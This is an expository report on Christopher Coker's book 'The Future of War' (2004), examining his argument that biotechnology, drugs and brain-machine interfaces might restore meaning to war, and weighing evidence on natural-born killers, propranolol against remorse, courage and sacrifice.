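# Christopher Coker's "The Future of War: The Re-Enchantment of War in the Twenty-First Century" (2004)

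## The book and its claim that war had lost its meaning

*The Future of War: The Re-Enchantment of War in the Twenty-First Century* is a short book by the British scholar Christopher Coker. He argued that biotechnology and information technology could restore to war the human meaning that the industrial slaughter of the twentieth century had taken away. The same technologies might produce a "post-human" soldier, whose body or mind had been altered beyond the ordinary human range by machines, drugs or genetic change.

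Coker (1953–2023) studied at Cambridge and Oxford in the 1970s and, according to Stratagem's obituary *Christopher Coker*, spent his entire academic career from 1982 at the London School of Economics (LSE). He was professor of international relations there until he retired in 2019, according to LSE's biography. He wrote nearly thirty books, the early ones on NATO, American power and South Africa. From the mid-1990s he wrote increasingly about what war means to the people who wage it. He lectured regularly to soldiers at defence colleges in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, and served twice on the council of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank.

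Blackwell published *The Future of War* on 2 September 2004 in its Blackwell Manifestos, a series in which established scholars argued a case for a broad readership. The book is brief, at 162 pages in the Texas A&M library's record of *The future of war*. Michael Evans, of Australia's Royal Military College, Duntroon, wrote the foreword. The publisher's page for *The Future of War* lists six chapters:

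1. "The Re-Enchantment of War", which shares its title with the book's subtitle and opens the case.
2. "The Warrior of The Future: Memes or Genes?", on whether culture or biology makes a warrior. A meme, in the biologist Richard Dawkins's coinage, is an idea or habit that spreads from person to person by imitation.
3. "Towards Post Human Warfare", on the altered soldier.
4. "Beyond The Death Threshold".
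5. "The Death of Sacrifice", on whether death in war can still count as a gift to others.
6. "To be Concluded?"

Coker made much of the same argument in *Biotechnology and War* (2004), an Australian Army Journal article that came out shortly before the book. This report takes the history of the warrior and the definition of death as sacrifice from that article, the outline of the chapters from the book's contents list, and the promise that soldiers would find their humanity again from the publisher's description. It takes two passages of the book from Rune Henriksen's *Does the West Still Need Warriors?* (2008), a doctoral thesis that Coker supervised at LSE.

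### Disenchantment

The subtitle plays on "the disenchantment of the world", a phrase the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) used in *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave in Munich in 1917. Weber meant that modern people believe they could find out how anything around them works, even if they never do. A tram passenger usually has no idea what makes the tram move, and Weber thought a hunter in a tribal society knew far more about his own tools. But the passenger believes that anyone who wanted to could find out, and that nobody has to placate a spirit before the tram will start. Once people take that attitude to everything, calculation and technique replace mystery. Weber thought this brought a loss as well as a gain, because people can learn from science how to reach a goal but not which goals are worth reaching, or what a life or a death is for.

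When war is disenchanted, a battle becomes a problem of supply, firepower and rates of loss, which a staff can solve without asking what the soldiers believe they are doing. Henriksen's thesis includes two examples that illustrate the change, though he uses them for other purposes. In the *Iliad*, a fighter boasts before a duel and puts his whole family's name at stake. In Vietnam, the American military measured its progress in body counts, and promotions depended on them, so officers inflated the figures. Those watching a Homeric duel learned something about the two men, whereas a body count measures output and would be the same whoever had done the killing.

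Weber himself did not think that war had been disenchanted. In a 1915 essay, written in the second year of the First World War, he said that war still gave the soldier something that otherwise only religion could promise, the belief that he knew what he was dying for. If he was right, mass armies and machine guns were not enough on their own to disenchant war. Coker's article argues in its own terms that war lost its meaning, and does not mention Weber or use his term. The link to Weber rests on the word "re-enchantment" in the book's subtitle and first chapter.

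### Three dimensions of war

Coker divided war into three dimensions. The instrumental dimension is war as a tool states use to reach political ends. The existential dimension is what war means to the warriors who fight it, including their sense of self. In a late essay, *Debating the Future of War* (2023), Coker tied this dimension to "lived experience" and to the material and spiritual power that fighting gives to those who do it. The metaphysical dimension is how people understand death in war as sacrifice. The article adds that this includes how a soldier interprets the meaning of his own death, and that the interpretation often belongs to a particular culture. In the 2023 essay, Coker emphasized the willingness to die rather than the willingness to kill, and held that this willingness to die is what makes war sacred to soldiers and civilians.

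A single attack can show all three dimensions. Suppose a platoon has orders to take a bridge. The instrumental dimension is the government's purpose. The road beyond the bridge leads to a port, and losing the port may bring the enemy to negotiate. The minister would be just as content to get the bridge by bribing its garrison. The existential dimension is the soldiers' experience of the attack. A corporal who runs across under fire finds out whether he can master his fear, depends completely on the people beside him, and may come away with a different idea of who he is. None of this figures in the minister's calculation. The metaphysical dimension is the meaning given to a soldier's death. If a bullet kills one of the platoon, the other soldiers, the family and the home town have to decide whether the death was a sacrifice or only a loss, and the soldier may have had a view on that beforehand.

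An attack can succeed in one of the three dimensions and fail in another. It may win the port but leave the survivors feeling only that they have finished a job, or it may fail and give the regiment a story that it tells for a century. If the government sends a missile instead of the platoon, the attacking side keeps the instrumental dimension and loses the other two. In these terms, the complaint that war has lost its meaning is that only the instrumental dimension is left.

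One passage that Henriksen traces to the book, a remark by Ernst Jünger, suggests what Coker thought was at risk. Jünger, a German writer who fought in the trenches of the First World War and kept a diary in the Second, wrote that war is unlike a cake that two sides divide between them to the last crumb, because "there is always a piece left". An account of war in terms of policy alone leaves out this remainder, which Jünger called the piece for the gods and believed raised fighting above mere brutality.

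In his article, Coker does not settle on where biotechnology would matter most. He thought biology was already influencing the instrumental dimension, as a way of thinking about operations. A branch of the US Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory had proposed that armies stop treating war as an ordered mechanical system and treat it as a complex one, sensitive to small changes, in which small, dispersed and adaptable units do best. Coker thought the 2003 invasion of Iraq fitted this model because it had struck at the leadership and left Iraqi society "largely intact". That verdict came too early, since by 2008 Henriksen could contrast three weeks of major combat in Iraq with more than four years of fighting afterwards. Coker expected biotechnology to influence the existential dimension in the future, but he wrote in his conclusion that the most radical effects might be on the metaphysical one.

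### From the longbow to the data processor

Coker uses "warrior" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, to mean someone for whom fighting is a vocation and a way of becoming who they are. Henriksen, who built on Coker's work, distinguished warriors from ordinary soldiers by their personal and existential commitment, and concluded that very few soldiers are warriors. He judged Coker's concept the strongest available but thought it needed a clearer definition. The unclear definition matters because Coker's article describes how warriors lost an earlier view of their profession, and a clerk in uniform may never have held that view.

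The first step was the longbow, followed by cannon. A knight showed courage by riding at an opponent and striking him. An archer could kill the knight from two hundred paces away, and skill with a lance was no protection. Under such fire, a man could still show courage by standing and bearing it. In Coker's account, courage therefore became passive, and people came to value it by "blows received, not blows given".

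The second step came with the mass armies that predominated in Europe after 1870. Machine warfare placed the fighter in a system in which he was judged, like a factory hand, by his productivity and predictability. In Coker's phrase, the warrior became a "worker". The history of military planning offers good support for this. Henriksen, drawing on military historians, describes general staffs of the period filled with railway experts, because railways had proved decisive in the American Civil War and the Franco-Prussian War. Coker added that armies have preferred to rely on collective units such as gun crews, which are easier to control and often far enough from the battlefield to be less emotionally involved. He also thought that the greatest cruelties of war had been impersonal, the result of remote decisions and routine.

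In the information age the worker became an information processor, locked into what Coker called a cybernetic world, one that regulates itself by feeding the results of each action back into the next. A soldier in this world reads a display, responds, and reads it again. Coker expected biotechnology to bring the next change, perhaps the most radical yet.

This history is very compressed. It runs from medieval archery to the computer in a few sentences and treats each technology as if it had one effect on everyone who fought. It fits the early twentieth century worst. Industrial armies were at their height in 1914, and so was the public sense that war meant something. The historian Michael Howard, whom Henriksen quotes, wrote that war then offered whole peoples "purpose, colour, excitement and dignity". Jünger survived the most mechanised slaughter Europe had seen and spent decades insisting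 that it had been a profound experience. The American Rangers who went to Somalia in 1993 had trained for years and, by the journalist Mark Bowden's account, still longed for a battle in which to test themselves.

Henriksen avoids the difficulty by separating war from combat. War, as governments and societies conduct it, has become increasingly instrumental, while combat keeps the danger, suffering and spectacle it had in Homer. This distinction divides Coker's claim into two. The claim that Western societies no longer find their identity in their wars is fairly strong, since most of their citizens never serve and their governments treat distant conflicts as risks to manage. The claim that individual fighters have lost the meaning of fighting is weaker, at least for volunteers in elite infantry and special forces, who are the most likely to be warriors in Coker's sense. It is more plausible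 for drone operators and analysts at screens, whose work involves little or no combat.

### Two forecasts in two years

Coker had argued at greater length that war had lost its meaning in *Waging War Without Warriors?* (2002). According to its publisher's description, past wars tested both individual bravery and a whole community's will to survive, whereas the West now fights wars that are "instrumental rather than existential". Coker traced the warrior spirit from the *Iliad* through Rome, which turned violence into a system, and compared it with Sun Tzu, the Islamic tradition and the Japanese kamikaze pilots of the Second World War. He saw the two cultures of war clash in the recent fighting in Afghanistan. His bleak forecast was that future combatants would be technicians or even machines, emotionally cut off from the battlefield.

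*The Future of War* reversed the forecast Coker had made two years earlier. According to the publisher's description, most commentators expect a battlefield of drones and robots with no place for human intuition or will, which is close to Coker's own view in 2002. The description presents the book as a "radically different view", in which new technology will free the warrior from the mass slaughter of the last century and soldiers "will once again find their humanity on the field of battle".

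In both 2002 and 2004, Coker thought that technology had turned the fighter into a component, but in 2004 he also expected a new kind of technology that would enter the warrior's body, where earlier tools had only extended its reach. A soldier altered in that way might be more than the operator of a system. Coker saw this as a possible way for the warrior to survive, though he was uneasy about what would come with it. The publisher's description is more cheerful than anything in the article, which ends by asking whether Western warriors will feel alienated from their own species. Its tone also seems at odds with the title of the book's fifth chapter, "The Death of Sacrifice". Antoine Bousquet (2013), in a *Book Review* for Global Policy, treated the works of 2002 and 2004 as parts of one philosophical landscape, and the article supports that reading.

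## Machines, drugs and genes: how the soldier was to be changed

In *Biotechnology and War*, Coker counted three revolutions in armed conflict since 1945: atomic weapons, information technology and biotechnology. He set aside the first because states still could not use atomic weapons, and argued that the other two were merging into what he called "digital biology".

Biology and computing depend on each other. Biologists could not have decoded the human genome without a huge increase in computing power, and they need the same power to manipulate genes. Computer scientists borrow from biology. An evolutionary algorithm generates many candidate solutions to a problem, keeps the best, varies them and repeats, roughly as natural selection does. Coker also drew a looser analogy between the brain and the Internet. Humans have almost the same number of genes as chimpanzees, so he traced human intelligence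 to the way brain cells connect.

The argument works well for genetics and brain-reading devices, which need computers throughout. It works less well for drugs, since chemists developed amphetamines and Valium without the information revolution. Coker did imagine one device that would join all the parts, an implant that monitors a soldier's heartbeat and releases a tranquilliser without the soldier noticing.

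### Technology that enters the body

Coker contrasts tools that extend the body with technology that enters it. The difference matters in practice because a soldier can put down a rifle but would still have an ear implant when off duty. He exaggerates the novelty of the second kind, since alcohol also enters the body and is, by his own account, the oldest way armies have reduced stress. The newer part of his claim is that engineers might make such changes precise and lasting.

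He sorted the technologies in two ways. One classification has three kinds:

- **Performative** technologies concern how people and machines work together, and what that is like for the person.
- **Behavioural** technologies turn molecular biology into a tool for engineering the body. In 2004 these mostly made up for injury or decline, as spare parts and cosmetic surgery do. Coker expected a later fusion of living tissue with machine parts.
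- **Normative** technologies are genetic manipulation and synthetic drugs, which extend what people can do beyond the range that natural selection produced. Coker thought they might also change how soldiers regard their enemies.

The labels are confusing. A pill that changes behaviour counts as normative, while "behavioural" refers mainly to rebuilding the body.

His other classification, by purpose, is more useful. Restorative technologies, such as artificial limbs, give back a lost function. Reconfiguring technologies adapt people to a new environment; Manfred Clynes, who coined the word "cyborg", was working on how to adapt humans to outer space. Enhancing technologies raise an ability above its normal level, and Coker expected much military research to aim at this. The same device can belong to different categories depending on who uses it. A robotic arm restores a function to an amputee,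 but it would enhance a healthy soldier who used it as a third arm.

American officers were already thinking along these lines. Gagliano (1998), in *The Soldier-Cyborg Transformation*, a paper for the US Army War College, described cyborg technologies that ranged from restorative to enhancing. Gagliano, an army doctor, had no doubt that cyborg soldiers would serve in the army of 2025 to 2030. Coker's dates were mostly later and varied with the technology:

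| Change | When Coker expected it |
|---|---|
| Drugs against fatigue and anxiety | Already in use in 2004 |
| Drugs that dull pain through the body's own opiates | The immediate future |
| Bodily modification to raise soldiers' abilities | Within fifty years, or sooner |
| Designed babies, and possibly better soldiers | Within fifty years |
| Genetic engineering of soldiers | Probably after 2050, if at all |

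The last two rows are hard to reconcile. A child whose parents chose its genes in 2054, fifty years after the book was published, could not enlist until the 2070s.

### Machines

Coker distinguished between joining people to machines functionally and physically. A functional link leaves the pilot's body unchanged, and designers fit the training, displays and software to the way the pilot thinks. His example was the Pilot's Associate, a programme that he dated from 1986 and linked to the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. Its software was meant to assess sensor data, check the aircraft's systems and the pilot's condition, and act by itself if the pilot could not decide. The pilot becomes one more component to monitor, a role that suits the data processor in Coker's history better than the warrior he hoped to save.

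Coker described work by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) on physically linking brains to machines. DARPA wanted to work out how the brain controls movement and then let the brain control outside devices in the same way. Experimenters had already sent signals from monkeys' brains over the Internet to move a robotic arm hundreds of miles away. Coker thought this might lead to warriors who operated weapons by thought. He also mentioned projectors that throw images straight onto the retina and US Air Force research into growing neurons in silicon chips.

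DARPA later tried to build an interface for healthy troops, announcing its Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme, or N3, in March 2018. The following year it funded six organisations to develop wearable devices, which it said service members might use to control swarms of drones or defend computer networks (DARPA, 2019). DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* specifies that a device had to read from and write to 16 separate channels within 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue, in 50 milliseconds. This is harder with a headset than with electrodes implanted in the brain, because skin and skull scatter and weaken the signal. DARPA wanted results in four years, which Krishnan Thyagarajan, who led one of the funded projects, called "an aggressive timeline" in IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program*. DARPA now lists N3 as complete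 but does not report that any unit uses such a headset.

So far, brain-computer interfaces have succeeded in helping people with severe disabilities, who have used them in clinical trials to communicate and move robotic limbs, according to *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. None of the devices had reached the market by December 2024, and researchers were still investigating military uses. GAO noted in 2022 that the Defense Department had funded research on hands-free control of drones.

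Medical need may still lead to enhancement. *Wounds and vulnerabilities*, an article on special operations forces as participants in experimental interface research, argues that scientists and the military should work more closely together. This could help injured service members and would give scientists some influence over later military uses. Coker was right that armies would want brain interfaces for healthy soldiers, but DARPA designed N3 to avoid surgery, so even this project left the machine outside the body.

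### Drugs

Coker expected drugs to matter sooner than genes. He reported that US Air Force pilots had used prescription drugs to stay awake for up to 72 hours, and that pilots had taken anxiety suppressants before combat. He also repeated reports that some special forces had received Viagra to raise their testosterone and so make them more aggressive, though this effect is doubtful because Viagra works on blood flow.

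Researchers on a Pentagon project, the Extended Performance Warfighter, hoped that magnetic stimulation of the brain might let a soldier stay awake, fight and make decisions for a week. Coker introduced this as work on "the genetically modified soldier", although the method he described involved no genetic change.

Coker's main argument for expecting more drug use came from sport. By his figures, erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that raises the blood's capacity to carry oxygen, can improve endurance by 10 to 15 per cent. Athletes took such drugs because they were under pressure to win, and he thought the pressure to win wars was just as strong.

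The comparison with athletes explains well why an army might be tempted to use EPO. Sporting authorities still ban the hormone in 2026 and test for it, whereas an army giving it to soldiers would not need to hide it. But EPO takes weeks to have its full effect, which suits an athlete preparing for a race on a known date better than a soldier who may have to fight at any time over several months. It also thickens the blood, which is dangerous for someone who is dehydrated.

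Valium and similar sedatives can ease a pilot's anxiety but also slow reactions, and Coker himself describes the modern cockpit as requiring split-second responses. A dose that calms a pilot may therefore make the pilot worse at flying.

Drugs needed the least new science of the three routes, and several armies had already issued amphetamines in the Second World War. Stimulants still postpone sleep without replacing it, and their effects wear off within hours or days, leaving the soldier much as before. Coker also imagined pills against guilt, which would do more to change who a soldier is.

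### Genes

An army can use genetics to choose among recruits, or it can try to change people's genes. Coker's examples all involved selection or the means for it. In the 1970s the US Air Force Academy turned away carriers of the sickle-cell trait, most of them African Americans. Carriers have one copy of a gene that causes sickle-cell anaemia in people with two copies, and the academy feared that carriers' red blood cells would weaken where oxygen was short. It dropped the ban in 1981.

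In 1992 the US military began collecting several million DNA samples from its personnel to identify the dead. Two Marines refused to give blood, citing their right to privacy. The legal battle that followed raised the concern that researchers might use the samples to look for the best military genes, or to weed out the soldiers most prone to fear.

Coker then turned to engineering, reasoning that if scientists could isolate genetic traits, they should also be able to strengthen them, giving special forces a greater appetite for risk and pilots more emotional stability. The sickle-cell case does not support this, because it involves one gene and a physical condition that a blood test can detect. Risk-taking depends on a very large number of gene variants, each with a small effect, and on upbringing and experience. Geneticists in 2026 can combine the known variants into a score, but it poorly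 predicts what any one recruit will do under fire.

Six years before Coker's article, Gagliano predicted that armies would select recruits by their genetic make-up, but he thought attempts to enhance complex traits such as creativity and leadership would probably be "fruitless". Coker himself called it "far too early" to talk of genetically engineered soldiers, and he thought cloning was more likely to supply tissue for the wounded than copies of a good fighter.

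### The "natural born" killer

Coker was interested in genes because he believed that a few people are born to fight. He drew on evolutionary psychology, which explains behaviour by the advantages it gave our ancestors. On this view everyone can be violent, but people use violence only when an unconscious calculation favours it. Coker added that some people are genetically more prone to violence. As evidence he wrote that 7 per cent of young men in Western society commit 79 per cent of repeated violent offences, and that 1 per cent of fighter pilots made at least 35 per cent of the kills in the Second World War. He concluded that natural born soldiers are rare and that training cannot make them. Because peaceful societies discourage violence, he thought they might run short of such people and have to "manipulate the gene pool" to keep fighting wars.

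The crime figure is believable. The criminologist Marvin Wolfgang followed 13,160 males born in Philadelphia in 1958 and found that 982 of them, or 7.5 per cent, were arrested at least five times before they turned 18, according to the Hoover Institution. However, only people who offend more than once can commit repeated offences, so Coker's measure was bound to pick out a small group. The small size of the group also doesn't imply a genetic cause. The Youth Endowment Fund's *A small number of people commit a large proportion of violent crime* cites a study in which 1 per cent of a population accounted for 63 per cent of convictions for violence, and adds that violent offenders are more likely than others to have lived through traumatic events. Coker himself conceded that violent young offenders make bad soldiers, because they are impulsive and resist discipline, so the crime figures have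 little bearing on who fights well.

The combat figures are more relevant. Coker cited no source for his 35 per cent, but other records also show that a few pilots scored very highly. *Killer Incentives* (Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2021) studied more than 5,000 German fighter pilots of the Second World War and found that the best 1 per cent scored 15 per cent of the victories and the best 5 per cent scored 43 per cent. The data leave out the majority of pilots, who never claimed a victory. Including them would raise the top 1 per cent's share, so Coker's number may be roughly right. In the Korean War, according to the National Security Journal, 5 per cent of American fighter pilots shot down well over a third of the Soviet-built MiG-15s that the US Fifth Air Force destroyed.

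Luck alone can produce very uneven scores. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Theory of aces*, tested this on the 2,894 German fighter pilots of the First World War, who had 6,759 credited victories between them. Against these stood 810 defeats, in which the pilot died or became a prisoner. If all the pilots had been equally good, each would have lost a recorded fight with probability

810 / (6,759 + 810) ≈ 0.107.

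The chance that a given pilot would win 80 fights in a row, the score of Manfred von Richthofen, the "Red Baron", is then

(1 − 0.107)^80 ≈ 0.00012.

That is tiny for one man, but among 2,894 pilots the chance that at least one would reach 80 is about 29 per cent.

Pilots differed in skill. About a quarter of those with a recorded fight lost their first, while only about 7 per cent of those who reached a fifth fight lost it. When Simkin and Roychowdhury allowed for differences in skill, they estimated that Richthofen was probably in the top 27 per cent, which is good but not exceptional. Even this may overstate inborn differences, because the calculation does not account for what pilots learned from experience. Ager and colleagues agree that luck mattered a great deal, but think differences in skill are also needed to explain the gaps between pilots.

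The best evidence against a purely genetic explanation is that the same pilots fought differently when their circumstances changed. The German forces' daily bulletin occasionally praised a pilot by name. Ager and colleagues found that when it did, pilots who had once flown in his squadron went from 0.7 to 1.4 victories a month, and their monthly death rate rose from 2.7 to over 4.1 per cent. They flew more missions and took more risks, apparently out of rivalry.

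Coker's case is stronger on temperament. More than 800 German pilots in the First World War never scored a victory and were never wounded or defeated, and many pilots did not go looking for a fight. The American aces in Korea were unusually aggressive and asked for extra missions. Willingness to attack seems to separate the best pilots from the rest, but a list of victories cannot show whether they inherited it. Comparing identical and fraternal twins could help separate the effects of genes and upbringing, but Coker offers no evidence of that kind.

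His two examples from the ground war fit his theory badly. He wrote that the Finnish sniper Simo Häyhä killed 219 Soviet soldiers with a service rifle during three months of the Winter War of 1939–40. That matches the count of Häyhä's division commander, who credited him with the same number again by submachine gun, according to *The Finnish Sniper Who Killed Over 500 Soviet Soldiers* (2026). A chaplain's diary records 259 sniper kills, and in his own memoir, which came to light in 2017, Häyhä put his total at around 500. Historians still dispute the number. Häyhä also had exceptional opportunities, because Soviet troops attacked in waves along predictable routes and sometimes gave him more targets than he could shoot at. Coker described born killers as men without remorse or reflection, but Häyhä called his tally a "sin list" and late in life attributed his marksmanship to "practice".

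Coker overstated how many Germans the American soldier Alvin York captured on 8 October 1918. He credited York with killing 28 and capturing 182. Bye (2007), in *A Reluctant Hero*, agrees on the number killed but gives 132 prisoners, as does York's Medal of Honor citation. Coker also wrote that York "single-handedly" killed or captured the equivalent of two German infantry companies, but according to the citation he was leading seven men. York had grown up hunting in the Tennessee woods and, according to the East Tennessee Historical Society, used that experience to pick off the machine-gunners. He had also registered as a conscientious objector and written "Don't want to fight" on his draft card, so a search for men born to kill would probably have missed him.

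## Whether an altered soldier can still show courage or make a sacrifice

Americans admired Alvin York partly because he overcame religious objections to fighting. If a drug had removed those objections, he would have had nothing to overcome. Coker's hope for the warrior faces the same problem, because technologies that make soldiers more capable could also take away their fear and remorse.

### The argument for re-enchantment

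Coker's article and the publisher's description of his book supply most of the hopeful argument, though neither sets it out in order. It has four steps:

1. Industrial war took agency away from the soldier. Coker makes this claim in *Biotechnology and War*, where mass armies turn the warrior into a "worker".
2. New technology gives the soldier back skill, speed and choice. Coker's article supports the first two, since he expects sharper senses, greater endurance and faster reactions. Choice is a reconstruction from the promise by Coker's publisher that technology will free the warrior from mass slaughter.
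3. Fighting has meaning for a warrior when the outcome depends on his own skill and decisions. This is also a reconstruction, though it is close to Coker's idea of a warrior as someone who becomes who he is by fighting.
4. War therefore regains its existential meaning. The publisher's description gives this conclusion without the reasoning.

The best argument for the hopeful reading comes from the trenches. An infantryman under shellfire in 1916 could show courage only by enduring it, and whether he lived depended mostly on where the shells fell. Suppose a future soldier belongs to a small, dispersed unit, sees and hears better than any unaltered person, and is still alert on a third night without sleep. He can find the enemy and decide whether to attack, and exhaustion is less likely to make him shoot a farmer by mistake. Courage becomes active again, as it was for the knight before the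 longbow. He can also show mercy, which an artillery barrage does not allow. Even a mild drug against panic might help, since a man frozen with terror cannot act with courage or mercy.

The claim that an altered soldier can still show courage or make a sacrifice is weakest on the question of choice. Faster reactions help a soldier carry out a decision but do not give him more decisions to make. A commander who receives everything the soldier sees may leave him fewer decisions. The designers of the Pilot's Associate meant it to act for a pilot who could not decide.

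### A pill against remorse

Coker worried about what soldiers would feel after killing. He asked what would happen if a pill could spare them a lifetime of remorse. His example was propranolol, a heart drug that came onto the market in 1964.

A frightening event releases adrenaline, which helps a person cope but also strengthens the memory. Propranolol blocks the receptors adrenaline acts on. If a person takes it soon enough, it should weaken the emotional part of the memory while the brain is still storing it. Kamieński (2012) explains in *Helping the Postmodern Ajax* that a soldier would remember the killing and the bodies but feel nothing about them. Researchers hoped the drug would prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which memories of a horrifying event keep returning as flashbacks and nightmares.

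The Village Voice's *The Guilt-Free Soldier* opens with an imagined soldier facing buildings where the enemy is using local families as human shields. He could return to base and look for another way to attack, but he calls in the artillery, reasoning that two weeks of pills will protect him from remorse.

Coker's passage on propranolol closely follows the Village Voice piece, repeating several of its phrases, but does not cite it. The piece came first, since Sanchez (2003) discussed it in *Soldier Soma* in January 2003. Coker was also imprecise about the science. He mentioned experiments at the University of California at Irvine without saying that they were on rats. The first human trial of propranolol for trauma was then under way at Harvard, with survivors of car accidents. He also wrote that propranolol short-circuits the wiring of fear, but The Village Voice uses that description for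 separate research at New York University. The difference matters because removing fear changes how a soldier fights, while the effect of dulling a memory is on how he later lives with what he did.

Trials have not shown that propranolol prevents PTSD. In the Harvard trial, emergency patients began taking it within six hours of the traumatic event and continued for ten days at full dose. A month after the event, 10 per cent had PTSD, compared with 30 per cent of those on a placebo, but by three months the figures were 11 and 13 per cent. Astill Wright, Sijbrandij and colleagues (2019), in *Pharmacological prevention and early treatment of post-traumatic stress disorder*, combined three trials totalling 96 adults. They estimated that propranolol lowered the risk of PTSD by 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 69 per cent reduction to an 83 per cent increase.

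A later analysis by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol*, is more favorable to the drug. It combined seven trials with 251 participants and found a risk ratio of 0.65, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.93. However, it mixed prevention trials with trials on people who already had PTSD, and Li, Zhang and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. In the treatment trials, patients took propranolol around the time they deliberately recalled the trauma. *A brief treatment for veterans with PTSD* sets out the theory behind this, which is that recalling a memory makes it briefly unstable. A patient who takes the drug while recalling a trauma under a doctor's care is in a very different position from a soldier who takes a pill on the night of an attack.

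Official guidance does not advise American military doctors to use such a pill. In their 2023 guideline, the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense found too little evidence to recommend for or against any drug immediately after trauma, according to Guideline Central's *Management of PostTraumatic Stress Disorder and Acute Stress Disorder* (2023). Health.mil's *Pharmacologic Interventions for Treating Posttraumatic Stress Disorder (PTSD)* (2024) lists three recommended drugs for established PTSD, which do not include propranolol.

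These results make Coker's example look premature, but they do not settle the moral question. The trials measured symptoms of PTSD in patients, not remorse in people who had killed, and someone may yet develop a better drug. Barry Romo, a Vietnam veteran, told The Village Voice that a young soldier might believe in the pill even if it did not work. Edmund Howe, a military medical ethicist, thought soldiers who expected to feel nothing afterwards might be quicker to use lethal force.

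Coker's "morally anaesthetised soldier" knows what he has done but is untouched by it. This is dangerous because remorse can restrain a soldier beforehand and lead him to speak afterwards. Kamieński's example is the 1968 My Lai massacre, which became public partly because soldiers who had killed Vietnamese villagers felt guilty and talked. Wolfendale, in *Performance-Enhancing Technologies and Moral Responsibility in the Military*, argues that any enhancement must leave soldiers morally responsible, and that guilt and remorse matter for their moral growth and psychological well-being.

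The scientists had a good reply. Roger Pitman, who led the Harvard trial, said that nobody would refuse soldiers a bulletproof garment to preserve the moral burden of war, and that there are "mental bullets flying around" too. James McGaugh, whose rat experiments at Irvine were the basis for the research, thought the real moral dilemma was sending people to war in the first place.

Their reply is convincing for a soldier whom PTSD would disable, but less so for prevention, because doctors cannot tell in advance who will fall ill. According to figures Kamieński cites, only 15 to 25 per cent of people exposed to trauma develop a chronic or complex disorder, so an army would have to drug everyone, including the majority whose distress would have faded anyway. Hurley, in *Combat Trauma and the Moral Risks of Memory*, argues that emotional memories may help people who have done violence to make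 amends and quietly accept their part in it, but does not oppose treating or even preventing PTSD. In practice, though, a drug that dulls the memory may relieve both the illness and the remorse.

A warrior can also break for reasons other than guilt. In Sophocles' play *Ajax*, the Greek commanders give the dead Achilles' armour to Odysseus, and Ajax, who believes he has earned it, sets out to kill them. The goddess Athena deludes him into slaughtering cattle instead, and when he comes to his senses he kills himself. Kamieński reads him as a traumatised soldier. In a passage of *The Future of War* that Kamieński quotes, Coker emphasises Ajax's humiliation and notes that he makes "no apology for his deeds". If Coker is right, a pill against guilt would not have helped Ajax.

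### Courage without fear

In *Biotechnology and War*, Coker wrote that making soldiers impervious to fear would make them "more courageous (or foolhardy)". By adding "or foolhardy", he conceded a problem that Aristotle had already seen. Aristotle thought that brave people fear the right things to the right degree and stand firm, and that anyone who feared nothing would be mad or insensitive to pain. Coker took a similar view in *The Warrior Ethos* (2007), writing that fear is there "to be controlled, or directed" through training and education (quoted in Kamieński).

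Courage may not require fear. An experienced bomb-disposal officer may feel calm while knowing that a mistake would kill him and leave his children without a father, and most people would call him brave. On this view, courage requires understanding the danger, having something to lose and choosing to go on. A soldier on a calming drug could meet these conditions if his judgement stayed intact.

Propranolol may impair judgement. Kamieński cites a gambling experiment in which people on the drug distinguished less well between large and small possible losses when they were likely to lose. A soldier on the drug might run forward because he had misjudged the danger, which is not courage on either view. But the experiment involved bets, and people may judge the danger of being shot differently.

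Even a soldier whom others rightly call brave could miss the existential gain of his act if he didn't know what a device had done and what he had done himself. If the implant that Coker imagined had secretly sedated the corporal who ran across the bridge, the corporal would have come away with a false idea of himself.

Coker's most extreme example is the film *Universal Soldier* (1992), in which the army rebuilds two men killed in Vietnam as fighting machines and wipes their memories with a serum. They have no fear of death because, as Coker put it, they are already dead to themselves. They have all the strength and speed promised in the hopeful argument, but fighting means nothing to them.

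### Sacrifice without risk

Making a sacrifice means giving up something valuable for the sake of others. Soldiers who die still do this, even if their risk of death was lower. If better armour cut the chance of being killed from one in ten to one in a hundred, a soldier who died would lose just as much.

However, rarer deaths may look different to everyone else. When many soldiers die, their families and neighbours can see the deaths as losses suffered for a common cause. A single death in a well-protected force looks more like a failure of equipment or planning, and the family asks who was to blame. According to *Death of the warrior ethos*, a discussion of Coker's 2007 book, he asked how a society that "no longer dreams of eternity" copes with death, and noted that death had become a risk to be avoided.

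A soldier who faces no risk of death can no longer sacrifice his life. Someone who operates a weapon from another continent may lose sleep or peace of mind, but Henriksen defines a warrior partly by willingness to die in combat, and the operator never has to show it. His moral position also changes. On one common view, soldiers are permitted to kill each other because each endangers the other, so a soldier whom nobody can hurt looks more like an executioner. Kamieński extends this argument to drugs. He recalls the French writer Alfred de Vigny's remark that a soldier is both victim and executioner, and fears that a drug against trauma, such as propranolol, would leave only the executioner. That goes too far, because a soldier who takes the drug can still be killed.

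Technology could also remove the soldier's attachment to life without removing the danger. Such a soldier might die for his comrades, but he would be giving up something he no longer valued.

The titles of the book's fourth and fifth chapters, "Beyond The Death Threshold" and "The Death of Sacrifice", suggest that Coker discusses these questions there. The contents list gives no summaries, so any account of his reasoning is an inference. His publisher says the book draws on Hegel, whose *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) describes two people who fight for recognition, with the one who will not risk his life becoming the other's servant. If Coker had this passage in mind, a soldier whose life is not at risk would have lost the traditional way of earning recognition.

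Sacrifice matters more in the conclusion of *Biotechnology and War* than the earlier pages suggest. Coker's move from the existential to the metaphysical dimension is consistent if the change in the soldier begins in the existential dimension and goes furthest in the metaphysical one. A drug first alters what a soldier feels, and a soldier who has stopped caring whether he lives can no longer offer his life as a gift. Coker did not make this connection himself. After defining the metaphysical dimension, he turned almost at once to what all human beings have in common.

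### Technicity and the warrior caste

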